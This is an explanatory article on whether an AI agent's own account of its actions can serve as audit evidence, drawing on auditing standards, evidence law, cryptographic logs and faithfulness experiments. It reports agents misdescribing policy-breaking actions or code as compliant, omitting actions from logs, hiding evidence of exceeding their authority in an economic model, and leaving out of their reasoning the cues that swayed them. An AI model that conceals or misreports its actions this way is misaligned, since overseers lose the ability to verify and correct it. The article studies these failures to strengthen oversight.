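# Can an AI agent's explanation of its own actions replace audit evidence?

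## What an audit of an agent's action has to establish

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can send mail, edit files, query a database or pay an invoice, usually over several steps towards a goal that a person has set, and it normally ends by writing an account of what it did. A user in a hurry may read only that account. An audit requires more, because an accountant, a regulator, a customer with a complaint or the firm's own security team has to establish what the agent did and may have to defend the finding against someone who disputes it. Whether the agent's account can replace logs, receipts and approvals depends on what the auditor wants to know and how the account was produced.

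### How a run works and what it leaves behind

The model produces only text. A separate program, the harness, does everything else. It sends the model the user's request, standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model responds with either ordinary prose or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments (for an email, the recipient and the attachment). The harness reads the call, may pause to ask the user for approval, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text so far. The model then receives the longer text and writes the next step. The loop ends when the model writes a message without a tool call, which is usually the final report.

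The model therefore has no contact with the mail server. When it reports that an email went out, its only evidence is the result that the harness pasted in. If a user asks an hour later why the agent sent that email, the model generates its answer the same way it generates any other text, from the transcript and the question. It has no separate memory of the run unless the harness keeps notes for it, and if the harness has shortened a long transcript, the model explains the run without the missing part.

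*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a teaching case to show the various records side by side. A firm's document agent may read one client folder, summarise it and email documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve every external email with an attachment before it is sent, and the approval must name the recipient and the attachment. On 4 March the agent sends an email, tx-19, and its log entry cites a permission numbered g-5531. On 6 March the agent sends another, tx-23, to a press address. The log entry for tx-23 cites no permission, only a click in the chat window under the account of a user called Alvarez. The firm's mail gateway records both deliveries.

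| Text or record | Who writes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | The model | While it works towards its next step |
| Final report | The model | At the end of the task |
| Log | Usually the harness | At each step |
| Confirmation | The agent's own interface | When a user clicks or replies |
| Grant | An authorisation server | When it issues a permission with a stated scope and period |
| Receipt | The tool, a gateway or the receiving system, which signs it | When the action reaches it |
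| Effect record | Usually the affected system | Before and after the action |

The middle column matters most to an auditor. According to Zhao, whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. The agent's log is not an independent record, however detailed it is, but the gateway's delivery log is one if neither the agent nor its harness can alter it.

### Four separate questions

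The audit has to establish *what happened*, which for tx-23 means whether an email left the firm, when, to whom and with which attachment. The agent's log and the gateway's record both cover this, and in Zhao's case they agree. The gateway's record includes a fingerprint of the attachment that the gateway computed itself. The audit evidence also has to identify the system that acted. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) describes a delivery pipeline that approved the release of an AI system based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field, so nobody could tell from them which system they described.

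*Was it authorised?* An auditor needs a rule, and then a permission that was in force before the action and covers its details. According to the authorisation server's log, Alvarez approved grant g-5531 for the same recipient and attachment three seconds before the agent logged tx-19. The server holds no grant for tx-23, so Zhao concludes that this email broke the policy, provided the server's log is complete for the period. The click under Alvarez's account does not establish authorisation, because that entry shows only that the agent's interface logged a confirmation. Zhao cites an identity-management draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

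An audit has to establish what the agent changed. A tool's "success" message doesn't prove that the change happened. If the agent edited a file or paid a supplier, an auditor would want the file's contents or the account's balance from before and after, preferably from the system that holds them. If the agent sent an email, the gateway can show that it was delivered, but the firm has no record of what the recipient did with the attachment.

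*Why did the agent do it?* Gateways and authorisation servers do not record reasons. The trace can show what the model had read before it acted, such as an instruction buried in a document, and an engineer can rerun the agent without that document to see whether its behaviour changes. The remaining evidence is the agent's reasoning text and explanations, and only experiments can show whether these are faithful to the real causes. Human reasons are no easier to recover. According to Zhao, even a complete set of records could not show what Alvarez understood or intended.

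For the first three questions, there is, or could be, a record not written by the agent to compare with its account. For the fourth, there may be little evidence besides the account itself, so it is tempting to rely on the account where it is hardest to check.

### How auditors rank evidence

Financial auditors routinely deal with parties who describe their own conduct, and two standards govern what they may accept as evidence. *AS 1105* applies in the United States and comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. Elsewhere, many auditors follow ISA 500, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The British regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), has issued its own edition, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020).

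The two documents rank evidence in much the same way. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. Internal records are more reliable when the company has effective controls over them. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes through someone else, and originals are better than copies. The FRC adds that written evidence is more reliable than oral evidence, so the minutes of a meeting are more reliable than a later oral account of what people said there. It also warns that these generalisations have important exceptions, since an independent source may know too little.

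Auditors question people throughout an audit, a recognised procedure they call inquiry. But according to the PCAOB, inquiry of company personnel "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to support a conclusion that a control works. The FRC says inquiry may well produce evidence of a misstatement but is not ordinarily enough to show that there is none. Applied to agents, this would mean that a final report of a deleted table is worth following up at once, while a final report of a clean run is very weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

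The standards concern human staff, so applying them to a model is an analogy, but it seems a fair one. An agent's explanation comes from inside the audited organisation, and the agent composes it after the event. Although the explanation is written, it is more like someone's later recollection of a meeting than the minutes, because the model composes it on request. Asking the agent again doesn't help much. The PCAOB notes that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, and five explanations from one model are evidence of the same type.

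The FRC treats questions of intent separately. It concedes that there may be little evidence to corroborate what managers say they intend, and suggests looking at whether they have carried out their stated intentions in the past, what reasons they gave and whether they were able to act on those intentions. The equivalent for an agent would be a record of how often this model's explanations have matched its behaviour in this kind of task.

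A harness log also needs testing, because auditors must test the accuracy and completeness of information that a company produces about itself, or test the controls over it. In accounting, *occurrence* means that the recorded events really took place. To check it, an auditor picks an entry in the books and looks for the event behind it. *Completeness* means that the record includes every event it should, so the auditor has to start outside the books. The FRC gives the example of a company that may have understated its debts. Going through the recorded debts would not reveal any that were left out, so the auditor should look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements. For Zhao's firm, checking completeness means starting from the gateway's deliveries and looking for each one in the agent's log.

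(One word is a trap. In auditing, a confirmation is a written reply that a third party sends straight to the auditor, which is strong evidence. In agent software it is a click that the agent's own interface records.)

The international standard may soon become stricter. *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), an August consultation paper from the Australian standards board (AUASB), summarises a draft that would require auditors to evaluate the reliability of information, not merely consider it. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes to weigh. Information would count as audit evidence only after an auditor had applied procedures to it, so an untested explanation would not yet qualify. This is still a proposal, and the IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments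 until 15 December 2026.

### The courtroom version

Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement that a person made outside the current trial or hearing and that a party offers to prove that its content is true. Judges generally exclude it, mainly because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. English civil courts admit hearsay but decide how much weight to give it, considering among other things whether the person made the statement at the time of the events and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent them.

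The American rule has an exception for business records. A company may introduce a record if someone with knowledge made it at or near the time of the event, the company kept it in the course of regular activity, and making such records was its regular practice. The record can still be excluded if the opponent shows that the circumstances make it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to introduce a statement that its engineer, who had since died, gave two days after a crossing accident. The Supreme Court refused because the railway's business was running trains, and the statement's main use was in litigation.

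Under the rule on admissions, a party cannot exclude its own statement from evidence when its opponent offers it. The rule also covers statements by employees within the scope of their job and statements the party has adopted as true. If a firm forwards its AI agent's report to a customer as the firm's own answer, the customer could plausibly use the report against the firm, but the firm could not use it in the same way to clear itself.

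By these standards, a harness log that grows automatically at every step looks rather like a business record, and an explanation that the operator requests after a complaint looks rather like the engineer's statement. But the federal definition of hearsay covers only statements by a *person*, so American courts have treated readings that a machine generates on its own as falling outside the hearsay rule. The party offering such output must instead authenticate it by showing that the process behind it gives accurate results. It is far less clear whether a language model's narrative belongs with machine readings or with human testimony. Even if a court admits the text, it must still decide how much of it to believe.

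### Hash chains and signatures

Vendors often offer cryptography as the answer to doubts about a log. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each new entry includes the fingerprint of the previous entry, so every fingerprint depends on all the entries up to that point.

Ordinary arithmetic is enough for a toy version. Suppose that three log entries carry the values 12, 40 and 25. Let each hash be three times the previous hash plus the new value, keeping only the last two digits:

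- first entry: 12
- second entry: 3 × 12 + 40 = 76
- third entry: 3 × 76 + 25 = 253, which leaves 53

An auditor who recorded the final hash, 53, on the day can detect a later edit. If someone changes the 40 to 41, the second hash becomes 77 and the third becomes 56. This toy hash is easy to cheat, because also changing the 25 to 22 brings the final hash back to 53. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows how to find such a compensating change.

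The check works only if the auditor has the 53 from a source other than the log. Whoever controls the log can change the 40, recompute everything after it and hand over an internally consistent chain that ends in 56. Zhao therefore asks whether a party outside the operator holds a checkpoint, a copy of the hash from an earlier date.

A digital signature links the final hash to a signer. The signer computes the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that hash. But if the harness holds the secret key, it can produce a valid signature whether the recorded number is 53 or 56.

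Both devices protect integrity by revealing changes to sealed entries. They do not ensure that an entry was accurate in the first place, so if the harness wrote down the wrong recipient, the chain preserves the error. They also cannot reveal that an entry was never written. If the agent took a fourth action and the harness skipped it, the chain would still run 12, 76, 53, and both the signature and the checkpoint would still match. In Zhao's case, the agent's signed and chained log passes verification with three external emails in it, but the gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the extra email outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have been using the account, and the cryptography cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

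### What the law requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, or to users' monitoring of its operation. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

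For an agent that sends email or moves money, the article does not list which tool arguments or grants to record, and it does not require that anything other than the operator's own software write the log. Zhao objects that the duty to record does not settle which records would decide a given claim. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss failures in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. Many agents will fall outside the article, because the high-risk label depends on what a system is for.

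The duty does not yet apply, because an amending act postponed it a few days before it was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration (Annex III of the Act), and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products that already fall under EU safety law (Annex I). The amending act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for easing the burden on companies. For systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, it also gives the office's inspectors a power to examine and copy records and a separate power to ask staff for explanations and record the answers, so inspectors can compare the explanations with the records.

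Two of those standards deal with logging. According to the project records Zhao consulted, the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and the European draft, prEN 18229-1, was still "Under Approval" on 29 September. Zhao could not read either text, so the analysis leaves open which fields the standards will require and whether they will require a second writer.

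## Formal arguments about what an agent's own records can prove

A firm can keep every log of its agent's work and still be unable to show that a statement about the agent is true, because the statement may be too vague to test or the log may be the wrong record to test it against. Zhao addresses both problems by formally defining which claims an auditor could check and proving, under stated assumptions, what the auditor can conclude from records the audited party wrote.

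### What makes a claim auditable

In Zhao's definition, a claim about an agent is auditable when the parties have fixed four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that will decide it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the decision rule for getting from the records to a verdict

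An auditor can tell without opening a log that "Our agent is safe" fails this test. In Zhao's email case, the firm's statement that a person approves every external email is little better, because it doesn't specify a policy version, period, record or writer. Zhao rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March met version 3 of the firm's policy P-7. P-7 requires prior approval in the form of a grant, and a grant that the agent obtained on its own behalf does not count.

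The rewritten claim covers less than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it allows one approval for a batch of documents sent to the same recipient. A customer who read the original in a brochure would probably have expected more.

Zhao adapts the definition from ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts. Before accepting a job under it, practitioners ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. Zhao borrows only this structure and leaves out materiality (how large an error has to be before it matters), sampling and the auditor's independence.

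A claim can receive one of three verdicts. It is *contradicted* when the records establish that at least one action in its scope broke the policy. If the breach is something missing, such as a grant, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period. A claim is *supported* when there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of them complied. Otherwise the claim is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

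### The email case in five states

Zhao examines the March claim under five states of the evidence. The records are invented for the teaching case and consist of the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

In state A, the auditor has only the configuration, which consists of the list of tools the agent may call and the related settings. It lets the agent email any domain, although the task involves only one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do in March but contains no emails, so the March claim is undecidable.

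State B concerns tx-19, the email with a grant. The gateway logged the email's delivery four seconds after Alvarez's approval, and the logged recipient and attachment hash match the grant. Because three separately written records agree, Zhao finds that this email met P-7. The March claim remains open until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

In state C, the email is tx-23, which has a click in the chat window but no grant. The gateway shows that the email was delivered, and the agent's own log entry shows that the agent sent it. The server's grant log, if complete, determines the verdict. This one email contradicts the whole March claim, even if the agent behaved well for the rest of the month.

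State D is similar in that the agent's log names no grant for an email called tx-31 and lacks the identifier that would link the entry to other systems' records. But the firm lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. Someone may have approved a grant that no surviving record contains, so the verdict on tx-31 is undecidable. Zhao would report the lost log separately, as a record-keeping failure, and would consider it an error to report a policy violation.

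In State E, the signed, hash-chained log passes verification but contains only three emails, while the gateway shows four. The server has no grant for the fourth email either. Zhao doesn't call this a second violation, because the gateway shows only which account was used, not who was using it. The gateway's identifier for the program that sent the email would decide the matter, but the firm did not keep it.

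### Why identical records force "undecidable"

The proofs use a simple model. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may omit actions, but it never records an action that did not happen. Independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval. A *world* is one possible history of the period, including the resulting records. A decision rule is *sound* if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

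Suppose an agent sent two emails, both with valid grants, and logged both. In a second possible history, it also sent a third email without a grant and left that one out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log has to give the same verdict in both on the claim that every email had a valid grant. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable". This is Zhao's lemma, and the other results on which claims nobody can support follow from it.

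Contradicting a claim is easier than proving it. Suppose the records show an action in scope, and a complete grant log contains no grant for it. The model assumes that independent writers are accurate and that the audited party invents nothing, so the action must have happened. There can have been no grant, because a complete log would contain it. One such action is therefore enough to make the claim false in every history that fits the records.

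Three corollaries set out what support requires.

*Coverage.* Records cannot support a claim that the agent did nothing forbidden if it could have taken one more, forbidden action without changing any independent record. In that case, a history in which the claim is true and another in which it is false have the same records, so the lemma rules out "supported", however many compliant actions the log contains. The auditor needs evidence that excludes an unrecorded violation, for instance from a gateway that no email can bypass.

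Suppose an authorisation policy requires a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient or the amount. If the independent records show no approval for an action, or show one without the recipient, they also fit a history in which nobody approved that recipient, so no sound rule can return "supported". An approval that only the audited party recorded does not help, because that party's records could be the same whether or not anyone gave the approval.

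Integrity checks such as signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints cannot reveal an entry that was never written. They pass whether or not an entry was omitted, so they cannot justify a verdict of "supported". Zhao therefore treats a vendor's promise of "complete and tamper-proof" logs as two claims, and tests completeness against a record the agent does not write. This limit has some experimental support in *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint in which a hash chain over a harness's own log caught none of the planted omissions and fabrications.

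Each corollary gives a necessary condition, so a firm that satisfies all three may still lack support for its claim. An agent's log can therefore help prove a case against the firm, but it can never clear the firm on its own.

### An explanation under the same argument

Zhao does not treat explanations separately, but the argument covers them because an agent's final report is another record written by the audited party. Suppose the agent's report for March lists three emails with attachments. The agent could have written this after sending three, or after sending four and leaving one out. Checking the report against the log doesn't settle which happened, since the same email may be missing from both.

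An admission is stronger evidence than a reassuring report, which fails as proof because it would read the same if it were false. If the agent reports that it sent a document to the press without a grant, and the complete grant log has none, the proposition applies and the claim is contradicted. The proofs thus reach much the same conclusion as the auditing standards do about inquiry, but without judging the agent's honesty.

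### One missing field

The claim-checking method builds on *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026), an earlier paper from an overlapping group of researchers. *Auditable Agents* examines what an auditor needs to reach a defensible verdict on a single action. It represents the verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is whatever protects the record from alteration. Each element corresponds to one dimension of auditability.

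| Dimension | The auditor's question | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log shows a database call but not the query or the data that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log shows an email but not the blocked first attempt, the rewrite and the approval before it |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the action complied? | The log has no field for approvals |
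| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log shows agent B's call but not that agent A delegated the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Someone can edit an entry without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues argue that these five dimensions are enough. They treat timeliness and interpretability as parts of them, and privacy as a limit on how firms may collect evidence. The dimensions also depend on one another. Nobody can check a policy against actions that are missing from the record, and the other four dimensions are worth little without integrity.

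Their main formal result concerns *structural* policies, which a machine can check, such as a rule that a certain tool requires prior approval from the user. Each of these policies needs certain fields, and it is undecidable if one of those fields is missing from every recorded step that could help to decide it. Nian and colleagues concede that the result is not deep, but its practical effect is large. For example, if a log omits recipients, an auditor cannot use it to check a rule against sending client files outside the firm, however many entries it has. Zhao finds the same gap in the IETF draft on agent identity, whose minimum audit fields include the requested action but not its recipient.

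If the records don't show whom an agent wrote to, anyone could ask the agent, and a program could then use the answer to check the rule. But the verdict would rest entirely on the audited party's word, given after the event, so nothing would establish the integrity of the evidence.

The later paper improves on the earlier one in one respect. Nian and colleagues measure coverage as the fraction of policy-relevant actions that appear in the record, but an auditor needs the total number of actions to calculate it, and the agent's log cannot supply that total. In state E, coverage is three emails out of three according to the log alone, but three out of four according to the gateway, if the agent did send the fourth. Their integrity scale ranks signed records highest, above hash-chained and append-only ones, but Zhao's third corollary shows that even a signed record can omit the action that matters.

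A similar ambiguity affects phases of a run. Nian and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish an approval step that never happened from one that the harness failed to record. They suggest the log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, and treat this as an open problem.

### Justification as proof: the 2005 audit logic

Computer scientists worked on audits of this kind long before language models could use tools. *An Audit Logic for Accountability* (Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which "agents", meaning any parties that handle data, exchange files along with policies for using them. Nobody checks permissions when data is accessed, but an authority may later audit an agent and require it to justify what it did.

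One example is a policy that allows people over 21 to drink alcohol if they pay ten dollars. When Alice drinks a beer, her log entry records the action, the conditions that held at the time (she is over 21 and beer is alcoholic), and the obligation she met, which is a payment with its own log entry. Under the model's assumptions, the environment supplies the conditions as a package of signed facts, much as a driving licence certifies someone's age, so Alice doesn't certify them herself.

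When the authority audits Alice, she must supply a formal proof that the policy permitted her action. The proof may rely only on conditions and obligations that she logged with the action, and the authority can check every step with a program. If she didn't log the action, she can justify it only with a proof that needs no conditions or obligations. This gives honest agents a reason to keep logs. Cederquist and colleagues show that an agent passes every audit if it checks its permission before acting, meets its obligations and logs what it relied on.

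If Bob's proof rests on a permission he received from Alice, Bob passes the audit and the authority can then audit Alice. This procedure follows the chain of responsibility that Nian and colleagues later found missing from agents' logs.

Here the agent's account of itself can properly serve as an argument from evidence. The auditor does not need to trust the agent, because the premises are certified records and a program checks the steps. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be an explanation that cites its sources, such as "grant g-5531 covers this recipient and this attachment". An auditor can look that up on the authorisation server in a minute. The explanation saves some searching, but the auditor settles the question from the grant log.

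The 2005 system, like a modern agent log, can miss violations that the agent doesn't record. Alice chooses what to log, and the authority otherwise sees only the actions that other parties observed and supplied. Cederquist and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that an audit becomes more accurate the more the authority can observe.

The 2005 system differs from Zhao's over who bears the risk of a gap in the records. Under the 2005 rule, an agent that cannot justify an action fails the audit. The log entry for tx-31 names no grant, so the agent would have nothing to build a proof from and would fail, whereas Zhao returns "undecidable" because the grant may have existed. Both positions are defensible. Zhao asks whether a person approved the email, while the older rule requires the agent to show that a person did, so an honest agent could fail because of someone else's storage migration.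 A firm could adopt the stricter rule by writing it into the policy, and Zhao leaves open whether a missing record should ever count as a violation.

### Random audits and hidden evidence

All these arguments take the agent's behaviour as given. In an October 2026 working paper, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study how the prospect of an audit changes that behaviour. According to Market Business News, they model a provider that sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. In their model, the agent can stay within its authority, or exceed it and spend effort hiding that it did.

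In the model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent does not learn before acting whether the provider will audit it, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

An invented example shows why it matters whether evidence survives. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from an unauthorised action, the provider audits one action in 100, and the penalty is 2,000 points. If the evidence always survives, the expected penalty is 2,000 ÷ 100 = 20 points, which is more than the agent gains. If the agent can hide the evidence so well that only one audit in ten finds anything, the expected penalty falls to 2 points, and the agent still comes out ahead unless hiding the evidence uses up 8 points or more. The provider could respond by multiplying the penalty by ten. But if the agent can easily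 erase all the evidence, the chance of detection is zero, and no penalty will deter it, however large.

In the same example, hiding saves the agent 18 points, or 36 if the provider doubles the number of audits. In Gans and Holden's model, more frequent audits deter some violations but give the agents that still violate the rules more reason to conceal it. A falling detection rate among those agents would therefore not prove that the problem had gone away. Gans and Holden also suggest giving agents credit for stopping or for disclosing a problem, since an agent that earns points only for completing an impossible task may lose nothing by trying something forbidden.

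This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish that deployed agents weigh penalties this way. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) makes a related calculation for an idealised agent that reports how strongly each factor influenced its answer and chooses the report with the best expected score. When factors that the agent rated as important received more scrutiny, its best strategy was to leave out 36.9% of the factors. When the choice of what to audit did not depend on the report, its best strategy was complete honesty. Real language models adapted to the audit rule much less when they were not shown a table of rewards.

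For Zhao's firm, this would mean picking emails to check from the gateway's list, never from the agent's report of which emails were important.

### When the assumptions fail

Zhao did not test the method but proposed a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete records or re-sign a trimmed log, and then count the wrong verdicts. Until someone runs it, the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions, three of which are open to doubt.

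The least realistic assumption is that the audited party omits actions but never invents them. Language models do make false statements while working. *The Agent Knew* (2026) reports on 894 actions by four older models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, in simulated customer-service tasks. Before 26% of the 227 actions that broke policy, the agent told the customer something false that made the action look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. It never did so before the 667 permitted actions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that 22% of coding agents' reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. These agents misdescribed circumstances or work rather than logging actions that never took place, but their false statements give little reason to assume that an agent would never invent an action.

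The three corollaries still hold if the audited party can also invent entries. They establish that support is impossible in certain conditions, and invented entries only add to the histories that fit the records. The result on contradiction is affected more. In state C, the gateway proves that tx-23 left the firm, but only the agent's own log entry ties the email to the agent. If that entry could be false, the auditor needs the gateway to identify the sender, as with the fourth email. An auditor might still accept the entry as an admission against the firm's interest, but that would be a judgement about motives, outside the proof.

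Fabrication most undermines claims that the agent did some particular thing, such as running the tests. Zhao's verdicts do not cover these claims, but final reports often make them, and they include nearly everything a user wants to know from such a report. If the audited party can invent entries, its log looks the same whether or not the tests ran, so by the lemma's reasoning the claim is undecidable without an independent record. Fabrication does less damage to a claim about all actions, such as "Every email met the policy", because invented compliant emails cannot make it true.

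The assumption that independent writers are accurate can also fail. If the gateway misses an email, the auditor may support a false claim. If everyone believes the grant log is complete but it is missing an entry, the auditor may accuse the firm of a violation that never happened. The model also treats any approval from a signed-in account as the account holder's act. That would be wrong if someone had stolen the session or if the agent could operate the user's signed-in browser. So the auditor has to test the second writer too, and ask who administers it. In Zhao's case, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the server. That may be enough to settle a dispute between departments, but it may be less convincing to a customer who is suing the firm.

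There are also policies that no program can check. The hash in the gateway's log establishes which file left the firm, but whether the file identifies a client depends on its contents. Zhao lists a rule against disclosing identifying information among those that recorded fields cannot settle. Somebody has to read the attachment, so the firm has to keep it, and the decision rule would need to specify who reads it and what standard they apply. Rules about purpose are even harder to check. A policy might allow an agent to open a file only to answer a client's question, but the log would look the same if the agent had opened it for another reason. Cederquist and colleagues left purpose out of their logic, although privacy languages of the time included it. For rules about purpose, the agent's explanation may be the only direct statement of purpose available, so it matters how reliable such statements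 are.

A more general objection is that the lemma treats the mere possibility of deception as disqualifying, while working auditors accept reasonable assurance. A clean report might be good evidence without being proof. Suppose that 20 runs in 1,000 contain a violation, that the agent admits half of these, and that it never reports a violation where there was none. Of the 990 clean reports, 10 will be false, so a clean report lowers the chance of a violation from 2% to about 1%. That is useful for routine monitoring but would not settle a dispute about a particular email. The figure depends on how often agents admit violations, which researchers can measure only where they have an independent record to compare with the reports.

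## Experiments on whether models give the real reasons for their behaviour

An auditor who asks why an agent sent an email may have little but the agent's own words to go on. Checking those words requires knowing the real reason from somewhere else. Researchers usually get round this by supplying the reason themselves. They plant something in the prompt that changes the model's answer, then read the explanation to see whether it appears there. If the explanation matches the causes of the behaviour, it counts as faithful. (Whether a model truthfully lists the actions it took is a separate matter, with its own experiments.)

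### The cue test

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a question without any cue.
2. The model answers it again, with a cue in the prompt that points to a wrong option.
3. If the answer has switched to that option, the researcher concludes that the cue influenced the model. All other cases drop out.
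4. Another model reads the reasoning text and judges whether it acknowledges the cue.

In an invented example, a researcher asks a model which of Rome, New York, Madrid and Beijing lies furthest north. The model compares latitudes and correctly picks Rome. The researcher then adds a line saying that a Stanford geography professor believes the answer is New York. This time the model picks New York and explains that its winters are much colder than Rome's. That is true, but the explanation leaves out the professor's opinion, which is what changed the model's answer. If the model had openly given that opinion as its reason, the test would have scored the explanation as faithful, even though the answer would still be wrong.

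If the cue changes 40 of 100 answers and the reasoning text acknowledges it in 10 of those, the faithfulness rate is 10 ÷ 40 = 25%. The calculation excludes the other 60 answers, so researchers have few answers to score when cues rarely change a model's answers.

### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, according to Young. They arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards those these cues suggested, but their reasoning text did not mention the cues.

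*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) applied the test, with six types of hint, to two reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the model's answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning texts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long text is not a sign of faithful reasoning.

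Young's own rates were higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended heavily on the kind of cue:

| What the prompt tells the model | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag labelled as the answer key contains this option | 69.9% |
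| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

The models were more likely to acknowledge a cue that suggested cheating than one that applied social pressure. If agents behave similarly, their explanations could reveal a plainly improper influence more often than an ordinary one, such as deference to a senior colleague's opinion.

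The absolute figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here but 39% in the earlier experiment. Young attributes the difference to blunter hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When Young rescored the same cases with keyword rules and a panel of three models, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. Young did not check either scoring method against human labels.

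Models acknowledged the cue far less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of reasoning texts and 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although final answers may omit the cue simply because they are short. Either way, a firm that keeps the answers and deletes the reasoning text loses most of these acknowledgements.

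### Cues that arrive through a tool

The classic test puts the cue in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from files, emails and search results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, compared cues in the user's message with cues from these other sources on 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

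In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains evidence of the user's political leanings. The researchers put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They also compared a plain summary of the user's views with raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. They checked whether the answer followed the user's preference and whether the reasoning text included a decision to tailor the answer to it. Mentioning the preference alone did not count.

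All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded the decision less often for raw material than for summaries. This is discouraging for audits, because most of what influences an agent working through a client's folder reaches it as raw material through tools.

Instructions did not reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in unrecorded tailoring between the two routes narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven models where it narrowed, the main reason was that unrecorded tailoring became more common when the cues were in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

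The researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the model only continued from its result, so the experiment did not test long runs in which an agent chooses its own tools. It also scored opinions rather than actions. The main findings held when a second model did the judging, although the rates were higher.

### What reasoning text is good for

Even an unreliable explanation can save an investigator a lot of time. A log might list dozens of documents that the agent opened before it sent tx-23, the email to a press address, without showing which ones influenced that decision. An engineer might learn from one line of its reasoning text which document to remove first when rerunning the agent.

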